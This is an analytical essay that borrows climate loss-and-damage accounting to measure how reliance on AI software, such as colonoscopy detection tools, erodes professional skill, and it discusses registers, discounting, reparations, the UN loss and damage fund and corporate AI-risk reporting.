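Fankhauser and colleagues describe an economy as a set of stocks that provide flows of services. Forests and the knowledge of a workforce are stocks, while the timber cut or the patients treated in a year are flows. National accounts record mainly the flows that people pay for, so a stock can shrink for years without affecting the accounts. Botswana has worked with an international partnership to add natural resources to its accounts, and the partnership estimates that these resources make up a third of the country's wealth.

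For the imaginary profession, the stock is the number of people able to work unaided, and a simple account of it would look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able at the start of the year | 1,000 | 820 | 520 |
| Able people who retire | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Newcomers who reach the standard | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Able at the end of the year | 980 | 800 | 500 |
| Missing compared with the baseline | 20 | 200 | 500 |

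These figures hold if careers last 25 years, nobody leaves early, people who once reached the standard stay there, and half of all newcomers keep reaching it. The decline then stops at 500, because from year 26 the people retiring are those who trained with AI, and only 20 of each 40 could ever work unaided. The decline would be faster if experts' skills also faded, and it would continue beyond year 25 if a shortage of able teachers caused more newcomers to fail.

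Retraining can slow or reverse the decline. If a course brings half of the failing newcomers up to standard each year, the profession still has 900 able people after ten years and 750 after 25. If the profession does nothing for ten years and then successfully retrains 50 people a year, it gains a net 30 a year and is back to 1,000 in about seven years. The decline would then count as damage in the climate sense, because people repaired it. If retraining doesn't work, the profession must rely on newcomers, and even if all 40 each year reached the standard from then on, they would only replace the people retiring.

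Going back to working without AI may also get harder over time. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models skill loss as a switching cost that people face when they leave AI and that grows the longer they have used it. In the model, skill erosion affects whether people can go back, but not how readily they adopt AI. A stock account should therefore include how long people have worked with the software as well as how many can work without it.

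### A one-page account for an endoscopy service

An account for a real service would need flows as well as stocks. Suppose an endoscopy service performs 10,000 colonoscopies a year with AI detection software, which is unavailable for 2 per cent of them. Suppose also that its doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen by six percentage points, as in the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. The yearly loss is:

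10,000 examinations × 2% without AI × 6 percentage points = 12 patients

Doctors would detect adenomas in about 12 fewer patients a year. For the gain from such software, Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with it and 36.7 per cent without it. If the service gained the same eight percentage points in its other 9,800 examinations, its doctors would find adenomas in 784 more patients.

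| Entry | This year | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided detection rate | 22.4%, down from 28.4% before AI | One observational study, compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points |
| Loss when AI is unavailable | 12 fewer patients with a detected adenoma | 3 to 21, if AI is unavailable for 2% of examinations |
| Gain when AI is available | 784 more patients with a detected adenoma | Many trials, but with higher detection rates than in Poland |
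| Training capacity | Doctors able to teach the unaided method, and trainees who reach the standard | The service can count both |
| Ability to check the tool | Share of planted software errors that doctors notice | Needs a regular test |
| Professional identity | Doctors' own descriptions of their work | Not suitable for adding up |
| Prospects of recovery | Unknown | Nobody has tested retraining |

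If skill is valuable only for the adenomas it helps doctors find when the software is off, the gain from using the software is 65 times the loss. A manager who counted only detected adenomas would also cancel any practice meant to protect the skill, because it would do more harm than good. If the doctors practised by performing 500 real examinations a year without AI, they would miss adenomas in about 40 patients whom the software would have helped, to avoid missing 12.

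The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the examinations done with the software on. Suppose a faulty update makes the software miss a certain kind of growth, and three months pass before anyone notices. That would affect about 2,450 examinations, twelve times as many as the service performs without AI in a year. Doctors need vigilance and pattern recognition to notice such a fault, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists declines in both among the reported effects of sustained AI use.

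In the hospital that Ehsan and colleagues studied, a physicist gave colleagues a way to practise this by starting a weekly bet. They predicted the software's treatment plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. An endoscopy team could do something similar with recorded examinations and keep the scores. But it would have to compare the guesses with a confirmed diagnosis, because a doctor who learns to predict the software's answers may also learn its mistakes.

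Training capacity is a stock, so a fall in it may not affect any patient this year. The service could lose its last good teacher in December and still report a record detection rate for the year. Professional identity is harder to record. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that overseeing AI instead of contributing to the work can destabilise people's professional identity. Some endoscopists may feel this strongly, while others may be glad of the help, so whoever compiles the account should quote them and not assume a loss.

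### Whether gains should offset losses

An account could subtract the losses from the gains and report only the net result, or it could report both. The main argument for netting is that an account of the losses alone would make almost any useful tool look harmful. A patient whose adenoma the software found would rightly object to a register that mentioned only the 12 patients who did worse. Climate accounting lends this argument some support, because Fankhauser and colleagues define the risk of loss and damage as a net change, which also counts any harm that becomes less likely.

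The gains and losses often fall on different people. Today's patients benefit from the software's extra detection, while the loss of training capacity harms trainees and patients twenty years from now. The gain also lasts only while the software works, so it can't make up for the loss when the software fails, which is when the loss matters most.

The gain and the loss can also have the same cause. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people who need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own circumstances to decide well. An investor, for example, needs to understand bonds and know how much risk she can bear. Her effort to learn gives her both kinds of knowledge and adds a little to what everyone knows. If an AI agent gives her advice tailored to her situation, she decides better today but puts less effort into learning, so she adds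 less to this shared knowledge. A net figure for this year would show an improvement even though shared knowledge is being depleted.

Netting also requires a reliable figure for the gain, which the service may not have. In the Polish clinics, even with the software on, the detection rate was 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived. Over 9,800 examinations, that would be a loss of 304 patients instead of a gain of 784. Zhou reports that a three-month trial at her hospital found no significant difference between the rates with the software (40.1 per cent) and without it (41.8 per cent). The randomised trials are better evidence than either, but if a service published only the net figure, readers would not see that even whether it is a gain or a loss depends on the study used.

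Separate columns are therefore the better default. The service can still subtract where the unit and the people are the same. Among this year's patients, 784 more detections minus 12 fewer gives a useful net figure of 772, but the service should not subtract a lost teacher from that figure.

### Counting the same loss twice

Adding up a stock's yearly shortfall can make a loss look much larger than it is. The imaginary profession is short of 20 able people in its first year, 40 in its second and 500 in its twenty-fifth. These shortfalls add up to 6,500, but the profession never had more than 1,000 members. The total is in person-years of missing capacity, which may be a sensible measure of how much cover patients went without, but the profession has lost 500 able people.

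A similar error occurs if an economist puts a price on the lost skill and also on the adenomas that doctors miss as a result. The skill is valuable partly because it prevents those misses, so its price already includes them. According to EMPHNET's *UN endorses Global Framework to strengthen disaster-related statistics*, the new UN framework lists damage to assets separately from effects on flows such as economic losses. Copying that layout would make it easier to see which figures overlap. Cascading losses could also be counted more than once, since a hospital, a medical college and a patients' group could each report the same teacher's retirement as a loss.

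### Discounting a loss that lasts for ever

Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they arrive. If the endoscopy service could never restore its doctors' skill, it would miss 12 patients a year indefinitely. The present value of a constant loss that never ends is:

present value = yearly loss ÷ discount rate

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a permanent loss of 12 patients a year is equivalent to losing 400 patients today. The same annual loss lasting only ten years is equivalent to losing about 102, so the permanent loss counts as only about four times as bad. At 1 per cent, the permanent loss is equivalent to losing 1,200 patients today, so the choice of rate affects the result more than most of the medical evidence does.

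One reason to discount money is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. This doesn't apply to a skill that is becoming scarce. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that a colony of animals is worth more if it is the last of its species than if it is one of many. The last few doctors able to read a scan unaided would be more valuable for the same reason. If the value of what they do rose by 2 per cent a year, that increase would cancel most of the 3 per cent discount, and the permanent loss would again be equivalent to 1,200 patients.

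Fankhauser and colleagues accept that people can discount non-economic items but warn that the right rate is hard to estimate and that adding losses up over time can hide important context. A register can avoid much of this problem by recording irreversible losses in natural units, without discounting, and listing the date by which someone would have to act to prevent them.

### Averages that hide a threshold

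Suppose the profession's 1,000 members work at 100 hospitals, ten at each, and a hospital needs at least three people who can work without the software to stay open when it fails. After 25 years, the average is five such people per hospital. If every hospital has five, all of them can stay open during a failure, but if half have ten and the other half have none, 50 would have to close. Since the average is the same in both cases, the account should report how many hospitals have fewer than three.

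Crossing a threshold can also turn a loss into a continuing decline. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, if people readily cut their effort when good advice is available, shared knowledge eventually settles at a high level if it starts above a tipping point and dwindles to nothing if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses wherever it starts. A community could therefore lose the same amount of knowledge in two successive years and recover only from the first loss. In a policy summary of the model, the MIT Stone Center concludes that the remedy generally requires a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild shared knowledge above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy.

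The model is a warning about what could happen, and its assumptions are open to challenge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that it lacks overlapping generations and argues that adding them would change its central results. Older people who learned before AI could preserve knowledge and pass it on. In Ide's model, which has overlapping generations, automation can slow the spread of skill without destroying it.

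Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, also concludes that collapse is not guaranteed, and recommends better ways of pooling validated human knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that this would help. Kallel calls the evidence partial. It includes a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline is in the flow of new answers, so it doesn't measure how much programmers know or how close they are to any tipping point.

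### What disaster databases miss

Climate institutions have little experience of accounts like these, because most of their data come from records of events. The *Data Structure and Content Description* for EM-DAT, one of the most widely used international disaster databases, defines a disaster partly as "an unforeseen and often sudden event". EM-DAT's public table has one row for each disaster in each country. The entry for a gradual disaster such as a drought can omit the start month but must include a start year. The database has 796 entries for drought but no class for sea-level rise or ocean acidification, although both are on the UN's list of slow-onset processes. Sea-level rise can appear in the data only through the floods it makes worse.

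The database also includes a disaster only if it kills ten people, affects 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help, according to PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*. An analysis of 104 countries, reported by PreventionWeb, found that small and medium-sized local disasters together caused 68 per cent of all economic losses between 2005 and 2017. If a register of lost skill had a similar minimum of 100 people a year, the imaginary profession would lose half its able members without ever appearing in it.

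UN agencies know about these gaps. *Experts agree on advancing impact assessment of slow-onset events*, from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), describes a 2023 workshop where specialists named unclear start and end dates and the lack of baselines and thresholds among the main obstacles. In 2024, the UNFCCC also found that monitoring frameworks for losses of biodiversity and ecosystem services were largely lacking, and called for inventories that store baseline data.

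A newer UN system, DELTA Resilience, deals with some of this. By October 2026, 35 countries had begun to implement it. According to UNDRR's *Disaster losses and damages tracking*, it sets no minimum size for events, accepts slow-onset events and measures damage to ecosystems against reference levels. These features would suit a register of lost skill. But DELTA still links each loss to a hazardous event, and a profession that trains 20 fewer people a year than it needs has no event to report. Its register would have to start from a regular count of the people who can still do the work.

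## Who records the loss, and what response is owed

Someone has to decide which skills to count before anyone can count the people who still have them. In a hospital, the managers would normally decide. They hold the staff lists and detection rates, but they also bought the software. Climate campaigners have long objected to a similar arrangement, in which outside experts decide what communities have lost.

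### Letting affected people name the loss

The Loss and Damage Collaboration's *Submission to inform the UNFCCC's NELs Technical Paper 2023* (2023) comes from a network of researchers, practitioners and activists. It credits the UN's 2013 paper with drawing attention to non-economic loss, but argues that later assessments treated the paper's types of loss as a ready-made list. It adds that Western researchers often chose the types, and that the people who had suffered the losses had no say. It quotes van Schie and colleagues' remark that researchers "keep looking in the same places". The studies of low-income countries that Tschakert and colleagues reviewed did not cover lost identity, which gives this criticism some support.

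A fixed list can also split up something that people experience as a whole. Pill, who studied Dominica and Barbuda, proposes a category called a "life function" for something that both supports a person's livelihood and defines who they are. A fisherman's boat or the small-town bookkeeper's work might be one.

However, the submission also quotes a paper that calls such losses "potentially infinite" because they depend on what people believe. A register would therefore still need common labels for sorting people's answers.

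### A values-based assessment, step by step

The Scottish Government's *Climate loss and damage* describes how researchers from two institutes, one in Bangladesh and one in London, asked people in north-central Bangladesh what they valued most in their daily lives and in the places where they lived. The researchers and participants then condensed the answers into a set of local values, which included family, religion, nature, education and health.

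Next, participants rated the importance of each value on a five-point scale. Younger people gave more weight to education and older people to health, while women gave more weight to mental health than men did. The researchers then used the values to assess economic and non-economic harm together. A damaged house, for example, could mean the loss of shelter, memories and a place to receive guests.

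A hospital could follow the same steps. It would first ask doctors, nurses, trainees and patients what they valued about the work, then ask what the software had changed. It should report each group's ratings separately, because an average could hide a disagreement between senior doctors who enjoy the extra speed and trainees who want more practice.

Doing this well takes time and money. In Malawi, researchers studying climate change, mental health and violence against women employed a gender equality officer, had a mental health nurse available during fieldwork and paid for extra support after the project. All the women accepted the offer of counselling. Few hospital staff would need this much support, but some might find it distressing to admit to a manager that they can no longer do their job unaided. A hospital would at least have to pay staff for their time and keep their answers confidential.

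The method has its own biases. People who can't attend aren't counted, and whoever summarizes the answers can still leave out an awkward one. People may also fail to mention an ability whose decline they haven't noticed, like some of the clinicians in Ehsan and colleagues' study. Interviews therefore work better alongside unaided tests than in place of them.

Someone also has to bring the evidence together. Mongabay-India quotes the climate finance expert Ritu Bharadwaj, who says that in India health departments record illness, education ministries record school dropouts and labour offices record migration, but these records are rarely combined. That makes it hard to see how one drought caused all three. A hospital may have the same problem if its training office knows who can read a scan unaided, its IT department knows when the software failed and its complaints office knows who was harmed.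 An independent body, such as a medical college, could combine these records with accounts from staff and patients, and would have less reason than the hospital to hide a decline.

### People who cannot come to the meeting

The researchers in Bangladesh could talk to the people whose lives they were assessing. But some of the people who will suffer most from a loss of medical skill are still at school. They don't yet know that they will become doctors, and by the time they do, the last person able to teach them the skill may have retired.

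The nearest substitutes are people who have recently been in the same position. Newly qualified doctors could say what they had wanted to learn but had no chance to practise. They would be imperfect representatives, because those who trained with AI may not know what the older training offered. A retired teacher could help fill that gap, but might remember the older training too fondly.

Climate institutions have tried to represent absent people by giving groups a formal voice. Youth, women's and Indigenous organisations can address the Board of the UN's loss and damage fund as observers, but this doesn't guarantee them influence. *Loss and damage fund board meeting reveals friction over World Bank role* (Hong, 2026) reports that at the July meeting, members negotiated a package of decisions behind closed doors and observers could comment only after it was adopted. A hospital could easily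 treat its trainees the same way by inviting their comments on a contract it had already signed.

When a public agency loses control of its decisions, the whole public is affected, though most people will never claim a benefit. A random sample of citizens would mainly reflect the views of people who like low taxes and quick service. Claimants, especially those who have appealed against a refusal, have more at stake and know more about how the agency works. A fair panel would give them extra places but also include taxpayers and staff, because all three groups have a legitimate interest in whether officials can still explain and change a decision.

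### Preventing, limiting and repairing the loss

The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits governments to work together to avert, minimise and address loss and damage. García-Portela sorts climate policies by when they act. Mitigation and adaptation are meant to keep people above the threshold for a dignified life before harm occurs, while loss-and-damage measures are meant to repair the harm afterwards.

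García-Portela divides those repairs into three kinds. Material reparations, such as money to rebuild a house, address temporary harm that economic means can repair. Victim-centred symbolic reparations, such as memorials, museums and the preservation of a group's arts and crafts, address permanent losses. They can't restore a way of life, but they can affirm its value and help the survivors keep their sense of identity. Agent-centred symbolic reparations are public apologies, statements of regret and commitments not to repeat the harm. They are meant to repair relations of respect between those who caused the harm and those who suffered it, so they work only if the responsible parties make them.

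Most of these responses have some counterpart for lost agency. The matches below are inferences.

| Climate response | Example | Counterpart for lost agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert | Cutting emissions | Protected practice without AI | Slower work, and no help from the software in those cases |
| Minimise | Early-warning systems | Retained manual capacity, with enough trained staff and written rules to resume work | A yearly cost for something that may never be needed |
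| Material reparation | Money for relocation or job training | Paid retraining, or outside experts who rebuild the method | Useless once nobody can teach the skill |
| Victim-centred symbolic reparation | Recording stories and crafts | Recorded expertise, such as films of doctors explaining difficult cases | Keeps the knowledge but not the ability to use it |
| Agent-centred symbolic reparation | A state's apology | An agency's apology to people it wrongly refused, and a commitment to human review | Makes little sense when a person delegated freely |

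The third response, retraining, requires preparation before the loss. Some climate scholars count insurance as a loss-and-damage measure, although people have to set it up before a disaster. García-Portela reconciles this with the view that such measures come after the harm by treating the insurance scheme as the means and what people later do with the payout as the measure. Retraining would work in much the same way. A hospital can decide to pay for it after a decline, but it will need to have kept a teacher and a set of old scans.

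Recording expertise costs the least of these responses, and its value is the easiest to overestimate. A film of an endoscopist at work could show a trainee what to look for, but watching it would not give the trainee years of practice. Similarly, the Scottish Government report notes that if a forest disappears, people can get other medicines but may still lose their knowledge of its medicinal herbs.

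Training people in a related skill is sometimes a better response. In Canada, caribou have declined and moose have become more common in caribou habitat, so the Nunatsiavut government supports workshops where First Nations hunters teach the Labrador Inuit to harvest and process moose. The Inuit lose part of their traditional diet but keep hunting for food. Doctors who no longer search for growths by eye might likewise learn to test the software that searches for them. They would keep some responsibility for diagnosis, though the hospital would still need a few people who could find growths without the software.

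In a separate study, McNamara and colleagues consulted experts, who judged education and the recording of traditional knowledge to be among the most useful responses to irreplaceable climate losses. The experts also chose community activities and activism. In workplaces, a union could similarly negotiate for practice time or for a right to overrule the software.

Lost autonomy has no good counterpart in the table. No payment or course would give a man back ten years of choices he left to an assistant, and a memorial to those choices would be absurd. An apology would make sense only if someone had manipulated him or hidden the risk. Nearly all the effort therefore has to go into preventing this loss.

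### Recognition without liability

Article 8 of the Paris Agreement lists non-economic losses among the areas for cooperation, but governments specified in the accompanying decision that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Before the Paris conference, the American Secretary of State, John Kerry, warned that treating loss and damage as a matter of compensation would "kill the deal".

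García-Portela argues that reparations are still possible, because a duty to repair harm need not depend on having caused it. For example, rich countries could pay because they can afford to. This approach doesn't cover apologies, which only the responsible parties can make.

The argument about responsibility has continued despite the exclusion. The Sunday Times (Sri Lanka) quotes Elizabeth Thompson of Barbados, a member of the Fund's Board, as saying that the countries responsible for the climate crisis need to pay for the resulting loss and damage, particularly after a decision by the International Court of Justice.

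Recording lost agency might require a similar bargain. A hospital or software company might agree to report fading skills only if nobody could use the reports in court. That could make the reports more honest, because staff often say more about mistakes when they don't fear punishment. But the Paris bargain suggests that people who give up the claim to compensation may wait a long time for any other help.

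### A fund with few results so far

Governments agreed in 2022 to create the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage and put it into operation the next year. Its mandate covers economic and non-economic loss from both slow-onset processes and extreme events, according to the UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. A UNFCCC presentation lists the emphasis on non-economic loss among the Fund's unique features.

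In October 2025, Mongabay-India reported that, in practice, the Fund did not treat non-economic loss as a separate component. Claire Miranda, a campaigner with the Asian Peoples' Movement on Debt and Development, told the outlet that the conversation about such losses hadn't really begun at the Fund. The Fund was relying on the Santiago Network, a separate UN body, for technical advice. Meanwhile, Bangladesh, Fiji and Kenya had begun testing their own measures of non-economic loss.

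Even without a separate component, a country can ask for money to protect a language or a burial ground. But its request has to compete for limited money with requests for roads and houses. The Fund set aside $250 million for its start-up phase, with grants of $5 million to $20 million. By the end of June 2026, it had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion. Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, reports that in July the Fund had only $474 million available for all purposes.

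Four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, were ready for the Board's July meeting, but the Board considered none of them. It added $92 million for a first package of projects and postponed the decision on that package to a meeting on 15–18 December 2026. At the UN climate talks in November, New Zealand was still arguing that it was too early to give the Fund more guidance because the Board had not yet approved its first requests. When those talks opened, three years after the Fund began, no request in the Fund's queue had led to a grant for non-economic loss.

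Smaller funders have moved faster. The Scottish Government paid for a programme in which Pacific communities and their local partners met in Fiji and chose the projects themselves. One project protects traditional knowledge through storytelling and conversations between generations. Others rebuild water systems and teach young people in Tuvalu about organic farming. The participants found the distinction between economic and non-economic loss foreign, which may be why they had no difficulty funding both.

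### The November 2026 climate talks

Governments failed to agree on an overall pact at COP31, the November talks in Antalya, Turkey, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) mainly blame the European Union for insisting that the text mention a transition away from fossil fuels. Like Hong and Palmuu, they write for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that generally supports developing countries.

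Governments adopted separate decisions on loss and damage. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the main disputes concern the amount of money and the speed of payment. Floods struck Nepal and China in late August, and the Fund's Board held its first extraordinary meeting, where it provisionally set aside $21.6 million to test accepting a request outside the normal period. Developing countries wanted the Fund to create a permanent procedure for paying quickly after a disaster.

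The final text only encourages the Board to learn from its experience so far, including that meeting, and omits an earlier draft's reference to the importance of adequate and predictable resources. But even the stronger proposal would have done little for slow losses, because an early draft tied rapid payment to triggers "after a climate-related extreme event".

### Who would owe what to whom

Climate claims at least have recognisable sides. Developing countries negotiate in established groups and direct their demands at industrialised countries, whose past emissions are documented. At the Fund's July meeting, a speaker for Indigenous organisations called for public money "owed by those historically responsible". The dispute is so familiar that Board members could argue over a single verb in the Fund's strategy. Developing countries wanted "urging" new contributions, while developed countries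 preferred "encouraging" them. The developing countries got their wording, but it brought no new money.

Lost agency does not divide the parties into those who caused the loss and those who suffered it. An island state can say that it did little to cause the rising sea, but a hospital whose endoscopists find fewer growths without their software chose to buy that software. The company that designed it, the hospital that set the doctors' schedules and the doctors who stopped looking carefully may all have contributed to the loss. The doctors may also have enjoyed the easier work, and many patients will have been better off.

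A reasonable way to divide responsibility is by what each party could have changed. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction when comparing a hospital and a retailer that use the same image-recognition model. Both control how they use the model, but neither controls how its developer trained it. By that reasoning, a supplier should warn buyers about evidence of deskilling and make it easy to switch the software off for practice. The hospital should provide the practice time, since it decides how many patients each doctor sees, and doctors should make an honest effort to use that time.

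The hospital is also the easiest party to ask for money, because it keeps most of the savings from faster work. It could pay for practice and retraining out of those savings without anyone proving how much of the decline its software caused. García-Portela's separation of repair from blame would let a hospital help its doctors this year instead of waiting for a court to divide responsibility between it and the supplier.

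Some people harmed by AI, such as a family that an agency wrongly refuses a benefit, have claims much more like those of an island state. The agency can correct the decision, pay what it owes and apologise. If it can no longer work out why it refused the family, it also owes a commitment to restore that ability. The fact that other claimants were paid sooner doesn't weaken the family's claim.

### What the largest companies say about lost agency

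Employers and suppliers could start by admitting that the loss is possible. In early 2026, Saeri and colleagues collected public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including all of the top 100. They looked for any statement that recognised one of the 24 risks in the AI risk repository, whether or not the company described a response. A language model classified the passages, and people checked every result.

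Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Acknowledgment was low for all but one of the risks closest to lost agency.

| Risk | Top 100 companies that acknowledge it | Estimate for the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, for comparison | 41% | 18.5% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |

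The exception, devaluation of creativity, has little to do with whether workers keep their skills. The four companies in the top 100 that acknowledged loss of human agency were all in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications.

In the same research group's earlier survey, experts rated the responsibility of organisations that deploy AI to address loss of agency at an average of 4.2 out of 5. Nearly all of the 100 largest companies deploy AI. The gap between this responsibility and what companies report may exist because, as Saeri and colleagues suggest, companies favour reporting risks to their own finances. A fading skill does a company little harm while the software works, and much of the later harm may fall on trainees and customers.

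The study measured what companies say in public, which may differ from what they do. A company could protect its staff's skills without saying so in its annual report, or acknowledge the risk and do nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample. The figures also don't directly cover public hospitals and government agencies, where some of the most serious losses of control could occur.

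Saeri and colleagues had also hoped to record what companies were doing about each risk. They found that 71 of the top 100 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but the companies rarely said which risk a measure was for. A promise of "human oversight", for example, could be meant to prevent discrimination, satisfy a regulator or keep staff in practice. The documents therefore don't show how many large companies are trying to prevent a loss of skill.

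Climate policy offers a more encouraging precedent for reporting than for compensation. Companies reported their emissions in whatever form they liked until common standards made the reports comparable. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar European firms. Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on the same few AI risks, plus others that depend on their industry and their role in developing or using AI.

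Lost agency has no agreed unit, as emissions do, so a reporting rule would have to start with things companies can count. A hospital group could report how many of its doctors had recently worked without the software, how many errors they caught in a test and how much practice time it had paid for. If it also claimed human oversight, it would have to name the risk the oversight was meant to reduce.
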